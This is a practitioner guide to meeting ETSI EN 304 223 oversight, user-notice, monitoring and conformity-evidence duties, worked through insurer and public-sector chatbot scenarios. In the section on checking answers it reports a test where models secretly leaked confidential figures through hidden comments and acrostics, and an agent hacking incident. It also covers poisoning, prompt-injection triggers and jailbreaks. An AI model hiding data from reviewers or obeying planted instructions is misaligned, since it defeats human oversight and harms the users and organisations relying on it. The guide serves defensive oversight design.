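An insurer that uses a hosted model can still ask its provider to do some of this. Provision 5.1.3-3 recommends that operators get assurance that outside parties can address the security risks they are responsible for. A general statement that the provider monitors its models continuously doesn't give much assurance, so the insurer could ask whether the provider monitors the model's internal activity, which attacks the monitoring covers, and how soon it tells customers about an alert.

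Choosing an open-weight model just for access to its internals is probably not worthwhile for a system that drafts letters, because the insurer would have to secure and run the model itself and hire people who can build probes. It might be worthwhile for an agent that moves large sums of money.

### Checking the answer instead

The insurer may not need to know how the model produced an answer if it can check whether the answer is right. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter offering €1,650 for a damaged car. The assessor estimated the repair at €1,900, and the policy has an excess of €250. A simple program can subtract the excess from the estimate to confirm the amount, and a handler can check the deadline against the policy. Computer code can be checked by running tests.

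The wording of 5.1.4-2 allows this approach, since it mentions explainable outputs only as an example of how to make assessment easy. A Developer could follow it by putting the estimate, the excess and the calculation next to the draft.

If a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they asked about, but they don't need to know why the model tried one approach rather than another.

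There is a strong case for settling for checks. A check that is independent of the model doesn't depend on its honesty, keeps working after an update and catches errors whatever their cause. If poisoned training data led the assistant to offer €2,650, the subtraction would expose the error just as well as an accidental one. An explanation may be unfaithful, and the experiments with reviewers suggest that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check, so it seems more sensible to build the check directly.

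Many outputs are hard to check because there is no right answer to compare them with. If the assistant ranks 50 claims by how urgently an investigator should look at them, the insurer can't calculate the correct order. It can only have experienced investigators rank a sample and see how much they disagree with the assistant and with each other.

Manipulated output can also pass every check. Suppose someone poisoned the assistant so that it favours one garage when policyholders ask for a suggestion. Each letter would be accurate, naming a real garage with the correct address and a valid licence. Only a count over several months would show that one garage gets 60% of the recommendations.

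An agent may do the requested task well while also doing something else. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers asked models to write a conference recap and secretly leak confidential figures. Astra usually hid the figures in encoded comments in the web page's code, where a reader wouldn't see them. Sol used subtler methods, such as image captions and the first letters of lines. An editor could check every fact in the visible text and still not notice the leak before publishing.

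The insurer can deal with some of this by checking more than the text on the screen. It can scan outgoing files for hidden content, compare the agent's tool calls with its task, and look for patterns across many letters. But each check finds only the kind of problem its designer thought of. Reasoning text and probes can sometimes reveal an unexpected problem, or show an intention before the agent acts on it. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in a real incident, and that OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running.

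Checks also reveal little about the causes of errors. If the insurer catches ten wrong payouts in a week through the subtraction, it still doesn't know whether a misread form, a faulty update or an attack caused them. To find out, it needs the logs, repeated runs with parts of the input removed, and perhaps the provider's help.

For most of its letters, the insurer could sensibly first automate the checks it can, then have handlers verify the rest against the sources, and use the reasoning text as an additional source of warnings. It should stop a payment if any sentence in that text is suspicious, but never release one because the text raises no suspicion.

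Checking can't replace an explanation that the law requires. If the insurer let a language model refuse requests to pay in instalments, the model's stated reasons might be plausible but unrelated to what produced the refusal. The insurer would do better to make that decision with a points table and use the language model only to write the letter.

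## What operators must tell users

EN 304 223 doesn't require anyone to explain an output, but its rules on telling users about the system are much stricter. ETSI gives operators eight duties to inform or help users, and six of them are requirements. One likely reason for the difference is that an operator can describe where users' data goes, or what the system does badly, without understanding how the model reaches its answers.

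| What the operator provides | Provision | Recipient | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security threats that the Developer can't resolve | 5.1.3-2 | End-users | No time given | Shall, but the level of detail is a "should" |
| Prohibited uses | 5.1.4-5 | End-users | No time given | Should |
| Reasons for using a poorly documented or poorly secured component | 5.2.3-2.2 | End-users | No time given | Shall |
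| Plans to update a model | 5.2.3-4 | End-users | Before the update | Shall |
| Where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored | 5.3.1-1 | End-users | No time given | Shall |
| Guidance on use, including limits and likely failures | 5.3.1-2 and 5.3.1-2.1 | End-users | No time given | Shall |
| Security updates, with an explanation | 5.3.1-2.2 | End-users | Proactively, with no deadline | Shall |
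| Help in containing a security incident | 5.3.1-3 | End-users and Affected Entities | During and after the incident | Should |

Operators must give users guidance on appropriate use, but telling them which uses are prohibited is, oddly, only a recommendation. This makes little difference in practice, because an operator can hardly explain appropriate use without mentioning what is forbidden.

Where the standard doesn't say when to inform users, it is sensible to do so before they first log in. For model updates, ETSI's guide suggests at least a month's notice and a month for users to test the new version. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, and in an example from the same guide, a company patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. Under the standard itself, operators need only give notice before the update, so they could announce an urgent one in the morning and install it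 at noon.

Most of these provisions also require the information to be "accessible". The guide takes this to mean formats that people with impairments can use, such as web pages that meet the WCAG 2.1 accessibility guidelines. A 40-page document can meet those guidelines and still make it hard for users to find out whether they may upload a file.

### How information reaches the user

Much of what an operator has to tell users is known only to the Developer. ETSI therefore requires outside Developers to tell operators how they handle data and to provide "all necessary information" for user guidance. Developers must also report threats they can't resolve and notify operators of security updates. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that they share their test findings and the design documents that describe limitations and failure modes.

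Suppose a vendor's tests show that its assistant often misreads tables with merged cells. If the vendor passes this on, the operator can tell staff to check figures from such tables. If it doesn't, the operator still has to highlight the system's limitations but may not know about this one.

Model updates are a bigger problem because operators must announce them in advance, but no provision specifically requires a Developer to warn operators about an ordinary update. The standard only recommends that Developers help operators respond to model changes, for example through preview access. A vendor that replaces its hosted model without notice can make it impossible for its customers to conform. The contract should set a notice period or let the operator stay on a named version until it is ready to switch. A contract is also the only way to bind a vendor that hasn't adopted the standard.

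When a vendor discloses little, an operator can fill some of the gaps by testing, which provisions 5.2.3-3 and 5.2.5-2 require anyway. For example, it could have the assistant summarise 100 old documents that its staff know well. If nine summaries contain a wrong figure, the operator can tell users that "about one summary in eleven had a wrong figure in our test", which is probably better guidance than the vendor would have written. But testing can't reveal where the vendor stores the data or who can read it. If the vendor won't say, the operator should limit the system to public information or choose another vendor.

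ETSI's guide describes a company that finds a fraud model on a public website. The model produces fewer false alarms than any other, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply more details. The company records how the model compared with the alternatives, scans it for known attacks, hires former members of the development team to help test it, and then tries it on low-risk cases. It tells the users involved why it chose the model and what it did about the risks, and asks them to report suspicious behaviour. Few operators will be able to hire a model's former developers, but the other steps are realistic.

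### A department with a browser-based assistant

NCSC-IE illustrates these duties with a scenario of a department with about 500 staff. The assistant has no access to mailboxes, calendars or shared files and works only with what staff type, paste or upload, so protecting data depends largely on the use policy. Staff may submit public information, working drafts and other non-sensitive content, but not personal data, case files, security-classified information or anything covered by a confidentiality undertaking.

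Before they get access, staff complete training on the policy, the assistant's limits, the risk of relying on it too much, hidden text in uploaded files, and how the vendor handles what they submit. A small group tries the assistant for four weeks before the department offers it to everyone. Staff report wrong or suspicious outputs to the existing IT service desk, so they have no new procedure to learn.

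The department checks every month that the setting that keeps its data out of the vendor's model training is still on. An update could reset it and make the department's statement about data use false without anyone noticing.

The department's training should also tell staff about its own log. The log records each user's name, questions and answers, and the security team reviews it monthly. ETSI's provision on data use gives review by employees as an example of what users need to know. Staff would have good reason to be angry if they learned about the log only during an investigation.

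A notice for this department could read as follows. The storage details, test results and contact details are invented.

> **Using the drafting assistant**
>
> Use the assistant for drafts, ideas and summaries of material that isn't sensitive. Never enter personal data, case files, classified information or anything you have agreed to keep confidential. The assistant can invent facts and sources, and it often misreads tables, so check every figure, name, date and quotation you plan to use against the original. Documents from outside may contain hidden instructions that change the assistant's answer, for example by making it leave out a risk, and nobody has a complete fix for this. Before you upload a file, the upload page shows you all the text the assistant will read. If you see anything unexpected, stop and call the service desk. The vendor stores your input in Ireland for 30 days and doesn't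 train its models on it. We keep a log of your questions, the answers and your file names for 12 months, and our security team reviews the log every month. The vendor doesn't publish what data it used to train the model. We chose this model because it made the fewest errors in our tests, and the intranet explains our reasons, the remaining risks and our extra checks. We will normally email you a month before the model changes, and we will tell you about any security update and what it means for you. If an answer looks wrong, or you have uploaded something by mistake, call the service desk on extension 4100 as soon as you can.

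The department can drop the paragraph on training data if the vendor documents its model well. It also has to send the messages it promised in the notice. One might read: "On 12 January, the assistant moves to a new model. In our tests, the new model left out more exceptions when it summarised legal texts, so check those summaries carefully. You can try it on the test page from 10 December."

Operators need to explain security updates to users as well as announce them. In one of ETSI's examples, a company stops its hiring chatbot from accepting Word documents, to prevent certain attacks, and tells staff why. Without the explanation, staff might think the upload page was broken and look for a way around it.

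### Warning users without helping attackers

A detailed warning about an unfixed weakness could help someone exploit it. Provision 5.1.3-2 only recommends the detail, so an operator can leave some of it out and still conform.

Warning users about hidden instructions often reveals little, because attackers already know about this technique and EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks of AI. There is also no complete fix, so an operator that waited for one might never warn anybody.

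Operators need to take more care when they tell users about a weakness in one particular system. Suppose the insurer discovers that its claims assistant skips the photo check whenever an invoice contains a certain sentence. The claims handlers need to know that they must open the photos themselves until further notice, but only the people who search incoming invoices for the sentence need to know what it is.

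Telling users about a system's weaknesses is harder when the users are potential attackers. If the insurer lets repair shops check invoices online before submitting them, the shops' employees are End-users, and ETSI makes no exception for users who could profit from a weakness. The insurer could tell them that the online check may miss manipulated invoices, that its result isn't final, and that a person may examine any invoice. These statements are true and would barely help a fraudster. An assessor might find them too vague, but the insurer could reasonably reply that the standard doesn't require a particular level of detail.

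### Whether people act on warnings

People can believe a warning and still behave as before. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might also agree with them when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

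The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

These two results differ less than they seem to. The warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's confidence that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09. The second effect was too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment, so the warnings may have helped a little. Flattery about a personal quarrel may also be harder to resist than a wrong figure in a summary. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether labels such as "may make mistakes" are equally weak, but they didn't test any.

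Evidence on ordinary disclaimers is thinner. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested short texts about finance, health and AI on 52 people. Some texts had a disclaimer in a banner at the top, or in plain or bold type at the end, and others had none. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. However, participants gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts without a disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for the rest, so these ratings are a poor guide to real influence. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

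Training may not solve the problem either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. They also cite evidence that fact-checkers' warning labels do reduce belief in false content. Each label concerns a particular claim, which may be why these labels work better than a general caution. An operator's software could similarly highlight any figures in a summary that don't appear in the original document, instead of constantly displaying "AI can make mistakes".

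An operator that sends its notice has met the duty to inform, but it shouldn't count the notice as a risk control until it knows people act on it. The Irish department could check this in its monthly log review. If staff submitted personal data 40 times in the month before a reminder and 38 times in the month after, the reminder probably had little effect, and the department should consider software that blocks such data.

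### Instructions that users can't follow

NCSC-IE's department expects staff to inspect a file's full contents before uploading it, which they can't do if some of the text is hidden. If an attack succeeds, the records will show that a trained employee broke the rule, even though the employee had no practical way to follow it.

The department is better placed than its staff to deal with hidden text. It could remove the text automatically, or convert each file to plain text and show staff everything the assistant will read, as the notice above assumes. In NCSC-IE's scenario, the department already restricts the file types staff can upload, if the platform allows it. When staff submit prohibited content, the suggested remedies include a clearer policy and tighter upload controls as well as retraining.

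Telling users to "verify the output" can be just as unrealistic. Someone who asks for a summary of a 200-page report can't fully check it without reading the report, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes a page. Checking the figures, names, dates and quotations they intend to use might take ten minutes. They could still miss something important that the summary left out, so the department should tell staff to read the original when a decision depends on it.

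Operators can't pass a risk on to users just by telling them about it, because provision 5.1.3-1.3 still requires operators to apply controls. Before sending a notice, an operator could test it by asking a new employee to follow each instruction. If the employee can't follow one, the operator needs to provide a tool or handle that risk itself.

### People affected by a system they never use

A claimant who receives a letter from the insurer's drafting assistant isn't an End-user and gets none of these notices. ETSI's category of Affected Entities seems meant for such people, despite the words "not directly affected" in its definition. The UK government's Code and ETSI's *TS 104 223* (2025) use the same wording here.

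Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* reads the definition as covering those "only indirectly affected". That reading makes more sense, but it still leaves out a claimant whose claim the insurer refuses because of the model's output. ETSI's guide gives as its example financial institutions that receive a surge of incorrect fraud predictions, but these are neither individuals nor technologies.

ETSI offers Affected Entities very little, even under a generous reading. Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends that Developers and operators support them during and after a security incident. It also recommends agreeing the process in contracts with End-users, which doesn't help anyone without such a contract. ETSI doesn't ask operators to tell affected people that a system exists or how to complain about it.

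Provision 5.2.2-4 may help affected people indirectly, because it requires operators to publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The owner of a repair shop could use it to report that the insurer's model delays every invoice with an umlaut in the shop's name. However, operators usually write these policies for security researchers, and most shop owners would just phone the insurer. Affected people have to rely on the AI Act and the GDPR to be told about an AI system's role in a decision or to get an explanation of the result.

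An operator can do more than the standard asks with little extra effort. Suppose an attacker poisons the insurer's fraud model, which then flags invoices from 60 honest repair shops for three weeks. The insurer should find those invoices in its logs, pay the ones it wrongly held and tell the shops what happened. If it shared its suspicions with other insurers, it should also correct what it told them. This will go much faster if the insurer has already listed who each system affects and how to reach them.

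For everyday mistakes, the insurer could add two sentences to its letters: "We used AI to help prepare this letter. If you think something is wrong, call this number and a person will review it." The person who answers needs access to the claim and the authority to change the result.

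## Keeping oversight effective after launch and proving it to an assessor

Review screens, explanations and user notices fit the system as it was when the operator tested them, but the system, its users and the rules it describes then change. The second scenario in the NCSC-IE guidelines shows how much work these changes leave for the operator, because the operator in that scenario built the system itself.

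In the scenario, a large department handles several hundred thousand public enquiries a year about entitlements and applications. It builds a chatbot with two versions. The public version answers general questions and directs people to the right process, while the internal version helps caseworkers find and apply policy. Neither version decides eligibility. The department runs an open-source model on a private cloud, so it is both a Developer and an operator under EN 304 223. For the calculations below, suppose the public version has 300,000 conversations a year, or about 820 a day, and caseworkers ask the internal version 2,000 questions a week.

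### Watching for sudden and gradual change

ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them for anomalies and unwanted outputs (5.4.2-2), so an operator can conform without ever reviewing its logs. It also only recommends monitoring performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security (5.4.2-4).

Sudden changes are easier to notice. NCSC-IE's department monitors the public version for abuse, unsafe content and jailbreak attempts, which are inputs designed to get around a model's rules, and sets thresholds that trigger a review. Suppose the chatbot normally refuses 4% of questions as outside its scope, and one day it refuses 15%. Someone may be probing its limits, or a new filter may be blocking ordinary questions about pensions, so staff have to read the refused questions to find out.

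To detect gradual changes, the department can rerun the fixed set of questions it used to test accuracy before launch. Suppose accuracy starts at 96% and falls by half a point a week. An alert for weekly drops of more than two points would never go off, although accuracy would have fallen to 86% after 20 weeks. The department should compare each result with the launch result as well as with the previous week's.

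A model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model, because people may start asking about different things or the correct answer to the same question may change. If the government raises an income limit on 1 January, the department has to update its test answers that day, or the test will mark answers based on the old limit as correct.

### Why an update can invalidate earlier tests

Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that Developers treat major updates as new versions and repeat the security testing, but ETSI doesn't define "major". Operators must run tests before they use a released model (5.2.3-3) or deploy a system (5.2.5-2), which partly makes up for the missing definition. NCSC-IE also expects retesting after changes to datasets or system prompts.

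Operators can easily retest a model and forget to retest the people who check it. Suppose the internal version gives 40 seriously wrong answers a week, mostly with a link to the wrong policy, and caseworkers catch 30 of them. A new model gives 24, but these are harder to spot, such as a correct rule with an exception missing, and caseworkers catch 12. The new model makes 40% fewer serious errors, but 12 now get through each week instead of 10. Caseworkers may also check less carefully after seeing the new model get so much right.

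Explanations also need retesting when the model changes. The chatbot links every answer to a source, and a new model may link to pages that are relevant but don't support the answer. Any confidence scores may no longer match actual accuracy, and a probe trained on the old model's internal activity probably won't work on the new one.

ETSI sets no intervals for retesting. The yearly penetration test in this schedule comes from NCSC-IE's scenario, and the other intervals are suggestions.

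| When | What the department does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Checks automatic alerts on refusals, missing links and personal data in answers, and reads 50 random public conversations |
| Every week | Runs the fixed questions and compares the results with last week's and with those at launch |
| Every three months | Plants errors to test caseworkers, and rehearses a shutdown |
| Every year | Runs a penetration test, restores the whole system from backup and reviews all thresholds |
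| Before a new model goes live | Repeats the question, security, source-link and caseworker tests |
| Before a new system prompt or filter goes live | Runs the fixed questions and the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests |
| When policy or source documents change | Updates the test answers and reruns the affected questions |
| When the caseworkers' screen changes | Plants errors again |
| After an incident or a missed threshold | Retests the control that failed and any control that depends on it |

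The department can't delay an urgent security patch until it has run a full test of caseworkers. It could run the fixed questions, install the patch, and have a second caseworker check important answers until the remaining tests are complete.

### Rehearsing shutdown and recovery

ETSI requires operators to create, test and maintain plans for incident management and recovery (5.2.2-5). It only recommends that operators ensure they can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1), but a recovery test that leaves this out is unlikely to be useful.

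NCSC-IE's department tests a kill switch for each version and authorises named staff to suspend the system or roll it back. The test should also cover what happens after someone uses the switch. If half of the 820 daily users phoned instead, at six minutes a call, they would add 41 hours of calls a day, enough work for about six people. Staff who know the phone lines can't cope will hesitate to shut the chatbot down. The department could prepare an ordinary search page that shows the official documents without AI-written answers.

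The two versions also share a knowledge base. If someone plants a false document in it, turning off the public version leaves caseworkers reading the same false information, so the department should rehearse shutting down both.

A known good state includes the model, the system prompt, the filters, the documents and the search index built from them. The latest backup may not be good. If a false document entered the knowledge base on 3 May and staff noticed on 24 May, every backup in between contains it. The department keeps a tamper-proof log of added documents, so it can find the date, restore the copy from 2 May and add back the genuine documents that came later. That copy will also have outdated rules and lack recent security fixes, so staff should update it and run the fixed set of test questions before they reopen the chatbot.

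### How an assessor can judge conformity

ETSI intends TS 104 216 to provide guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against EN 304 223. TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, according to a techUK notice carried by wired-gov.

ETSI's standard for smart consumer devices, which also sets outcomes and leaves the solutions to manufacturers, suggests what TS 104 216 might add. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, a separate specification, TS 103 701, provides the assessment method, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says it makes test results comparable. Without a shared method, two assessors can ask for different evidence for the same provision, so an operator should agree on the evidence with its assessor in advance.

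Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, can already help. ETSI (2026) argued at its launch that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that change through updates and new data. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a repeating method that works with many sources of requirements, so an operator could use it with EN 304 223. For the chatbot, it might work like this:

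| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: Scoping | The department lists the requirements that apply. If they conflict, law comes before standards, and standards before internal policy | Answers must not reveal personal data |
| A1: Operationalisation | It gives each requirement a metric, a threshold, a frequency and a way to measure it | At most 0.1% of answers contain personal data, measured weekly and at every release |
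| A2: Evidence gathering | Software collects the data and takes the measurements | A scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of answers |
| A3: Analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | 0.3% is above 0.1% |
| A4: Reporting | The department reports the result and updates the system's status | "Non-conformant", with a link to the scan |
| A5: Follow-up | Staff fix the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the fix worked | After a filter change, the next scan finds 0.05% |

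A cycle can start on a schedule, after an update or in response to an event such as a security anomaly. Stakeholders approve the plan from A1 at the start and again after significant changes to the system or its requirements.

In one of ETSI's worked examples, a support chatbot passes a test in which a scanner flags personal data in 0.3% of its outputs and log entries, against a limit of 0.5%. The chatbot handles 300,000 conversations a year, so assuming one answer per conversation, 0.3% would mean 900 answers. Some of these would be false alarms, which is why the fictional company doesn't require a rate of zero. But its only stated reason for choosing 0.5% is that its engineers documented it as an acceptable risk. The specification requires thresholds to be justified by the system's intended use and context, so an assessor should ask for a fuller justification.

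The other example uses the Population Stability Index (PSI) to measure how far current data has moved from earlier data:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the chatbot, qᵢ could be a topic's share of questions at launch and pᵢ its share now. Suppose pensions fall from 50% to 30% of questions, housing rises from 20% to 40%, and child benefit stays at 30%:

PSI = (−0.2 × ln 0.6) + (0.2 × ln 2) + 0 ≈ 0.24

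ETSI's fictional company sets its PSI limit at 0.20 and measures 0.27. Its report marks the system as temporarily non-conformant and sets a deadline for retraining the model. The chatbot would also exceed that limit, but its PSI shows only that people are asking about different topics. It may answer housing questions well, so the department should test those answers before changing anything.

Operators can use the method to assess themselves, give evidence to an outside assessor or support certification. ETSI describes a "living certificate" that a certification body could renew or revoke based on current data. The method works well for anything software can count, but software can't easily measure whether caseworkers feel free to disagree with the chatbot, so the department would have to add the results of tests with people. An outside assessor should also examine the metrics first, because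 the operator writes them and a perfect score proves little if they are easy to meet.

Conformity assessment under the AI Act is a separate process for high-risk systems. The public version only gives information, so it is probably not high-risk. The internal version could become high-risk if the department used it to evaluate individual claims. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to the legal process. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs and colleagues, questions whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems.

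### An evidence file for the citizen chatbot

A good evidence file shows that a control works with the current version of the system, not just that the control exists. The entries below are examples of evidence the department could provide.

| Provision | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4-1 Oversight capabilities (should) | Names of the staff who can suspend each version, and a timed record of their last rehearsal | A screenshot of the kill switch |
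| 5.1.4-2 Outputs that are easy to assess (should) | A test of how accurately and quickly caseworkers judged answers from their sources | A statement that every answer has a link |
| 5.1.4-3 Measures for oversight as a risk control (shall) | The risk, the target catch rate, and planted-error results with the current model | A policy that caseworkers verify answers, or results from an older model |
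| 5.1.4-4 Data owners' security controls (should) | Failed attempts to get internal guidance out of the public version | The data owner's signature on the design |
| 5.1.4-5 Prohibited uses (should) | The wording users see, and a log review showing how staff dealt with misuse | A clause in the terms of use |
| 5.1.3-2 Unresolved threats (shall) | A list of open threats matched to the warnings users receive | "No system is completely secure" |
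| 5.2.3-4 Notice of model updates (shall) | A dated notice on the chat page and a later entry in the release log | A release note published afterwards |
| 5.3.1-1 Use of people's data (shall) | The notice, and a recent check of storage, access and retention settings against it | A privacy notice older than the system |
| 5.3.1-2 and 5.3.1-2.1 Guidance and limits (shall) | Guidance that names failures found in testing, and a trial of whether citizens understood it | "AI can make mistakes" |
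| 5.3.1-2.2 Security updates (shall) | Published explanations that match the update log | An unused message template |
| 5.3.1-3 Help after an incident (should) | A rehearsal of correcting false advice, including the public notice and phone line | A contact address |

The file should also contain the recovery test and the monitoring alerts, with a note of what staff did about each alert. A dashboard is weak evidence if nobody can name a decision based on it.

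The public version doesn't require a login, so the department can't email the people who used it. If the chatbot gives a wrong deadline for three days, the department can put a correction on the chat page and brief its phone staff, but many people affected will never see the correction. The file should state this limitation, which is a good reason to detect errors quickly.

An assessor can test the file by choosing a random conversation from three months ago and asking which model, prompt and documents produced the answer. If the department needs a week to find out, its logs are poor evidence, even if its logging policy is excellent. A rehearsal that fails and then succeeds after a repair is more convincing than a series of perfect results, because it shows that the tests can find problems.

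### Why a complete file can hide ineffective oversight

Provision 5.1.4-2 of EN 304 223 sets no threshold for "easy" or "explainable". A Developer could add a link to every answer and claim to have followed the provision, even if most caseworkers couldn't tell from the linked page whether the answer was right. An assessor who rejected that claim still couldn't refuse conformity on those grounds, because the provision is only a recommendation.

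The same problem affects 5.1.4-3, a mandatory provision that requires operators to verify technical measures that "reduce the risk" through oversight but doesn't specify by how much. Caseworkers who catch 14% of the planted errors reduce the risk a little. The department could file that result with the design documents, the training records and a plan for the next test, and the file would be complete even though caseworkers missed 86% of the planted errors.

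ETSI's standard leaves the target catch rate to each operator's risk assessment (5.1.3-1.3), which is reasonable because no single number would suit every kind of system it covers. A 90% target might be too low for reviewers who release large payments and needlessly strict for people who check the tone of a letter. A universal number would also encourage operators to plant easy errors.

This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but not against requiring each operator to set and justify its own. TS 104 008 requires this for metrics with a pass mark, and EN 304 223 could have done the same without becoming less general. ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, may help, since ETSI promises more prescriptive specifications where necessary. But the topics ETSI lists are mainly deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright, and a Technical Report can't make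 anything mandatory.

### Setting a threshold from the risk

An operator can calculate the catch rate it needs from the number of errors it expects and the number it can tolerate:

Required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable errors / expected errors)

Suppose the department has a quality team that can find and correct ten wrong decisions a week before they delay anyone's payment. The old model made 40 errors a week, so caseworkers had to catch 75% of them, and they did. The new model makes 24, so caseworkers need to catch only about 58%, but they catch 50%. The department could improve the screen, expand the quality team or stop the chatbot from answering questions about the policies with the most exceptions.

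The measured rate should be somewhat higher than the target, to allow for chance. In a test with 200 planted errors, caseworkers would need to catch about 131, or 66%, for the department to be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 58%.

The department can also set a threshold for "easy to assess". If caseworkers need five minutes to find a policy themselves, an answer that takes five minutes to check saves them no time. The department could give them 100 answers, half of them with a link that doesn't support the answer, and require them to judge 90% correctly in a median time of at most two minutes. It should justify the 90% by the harm a wrong judgement could do.

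Nobody checks the public version's answers before citizens read them, so the department needs to limit how long a fault in them can go unnoticed. If staff read 50 random conversations a day and recognise every error, then within a week they have a 97% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 30% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. The department might accept a 30% chance of catching a broken link, but to catch wrong deadlines it could automatically compare every date in an answer with the linked page.

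In NCSC-IE's scenario, a steering group that includes the heads of IT security and the relevant units approves each stage of the launch. The group should also approve these thresholds before anyone runs the tests, because a team that has just measured 50% will be tempted to accept that as enough.
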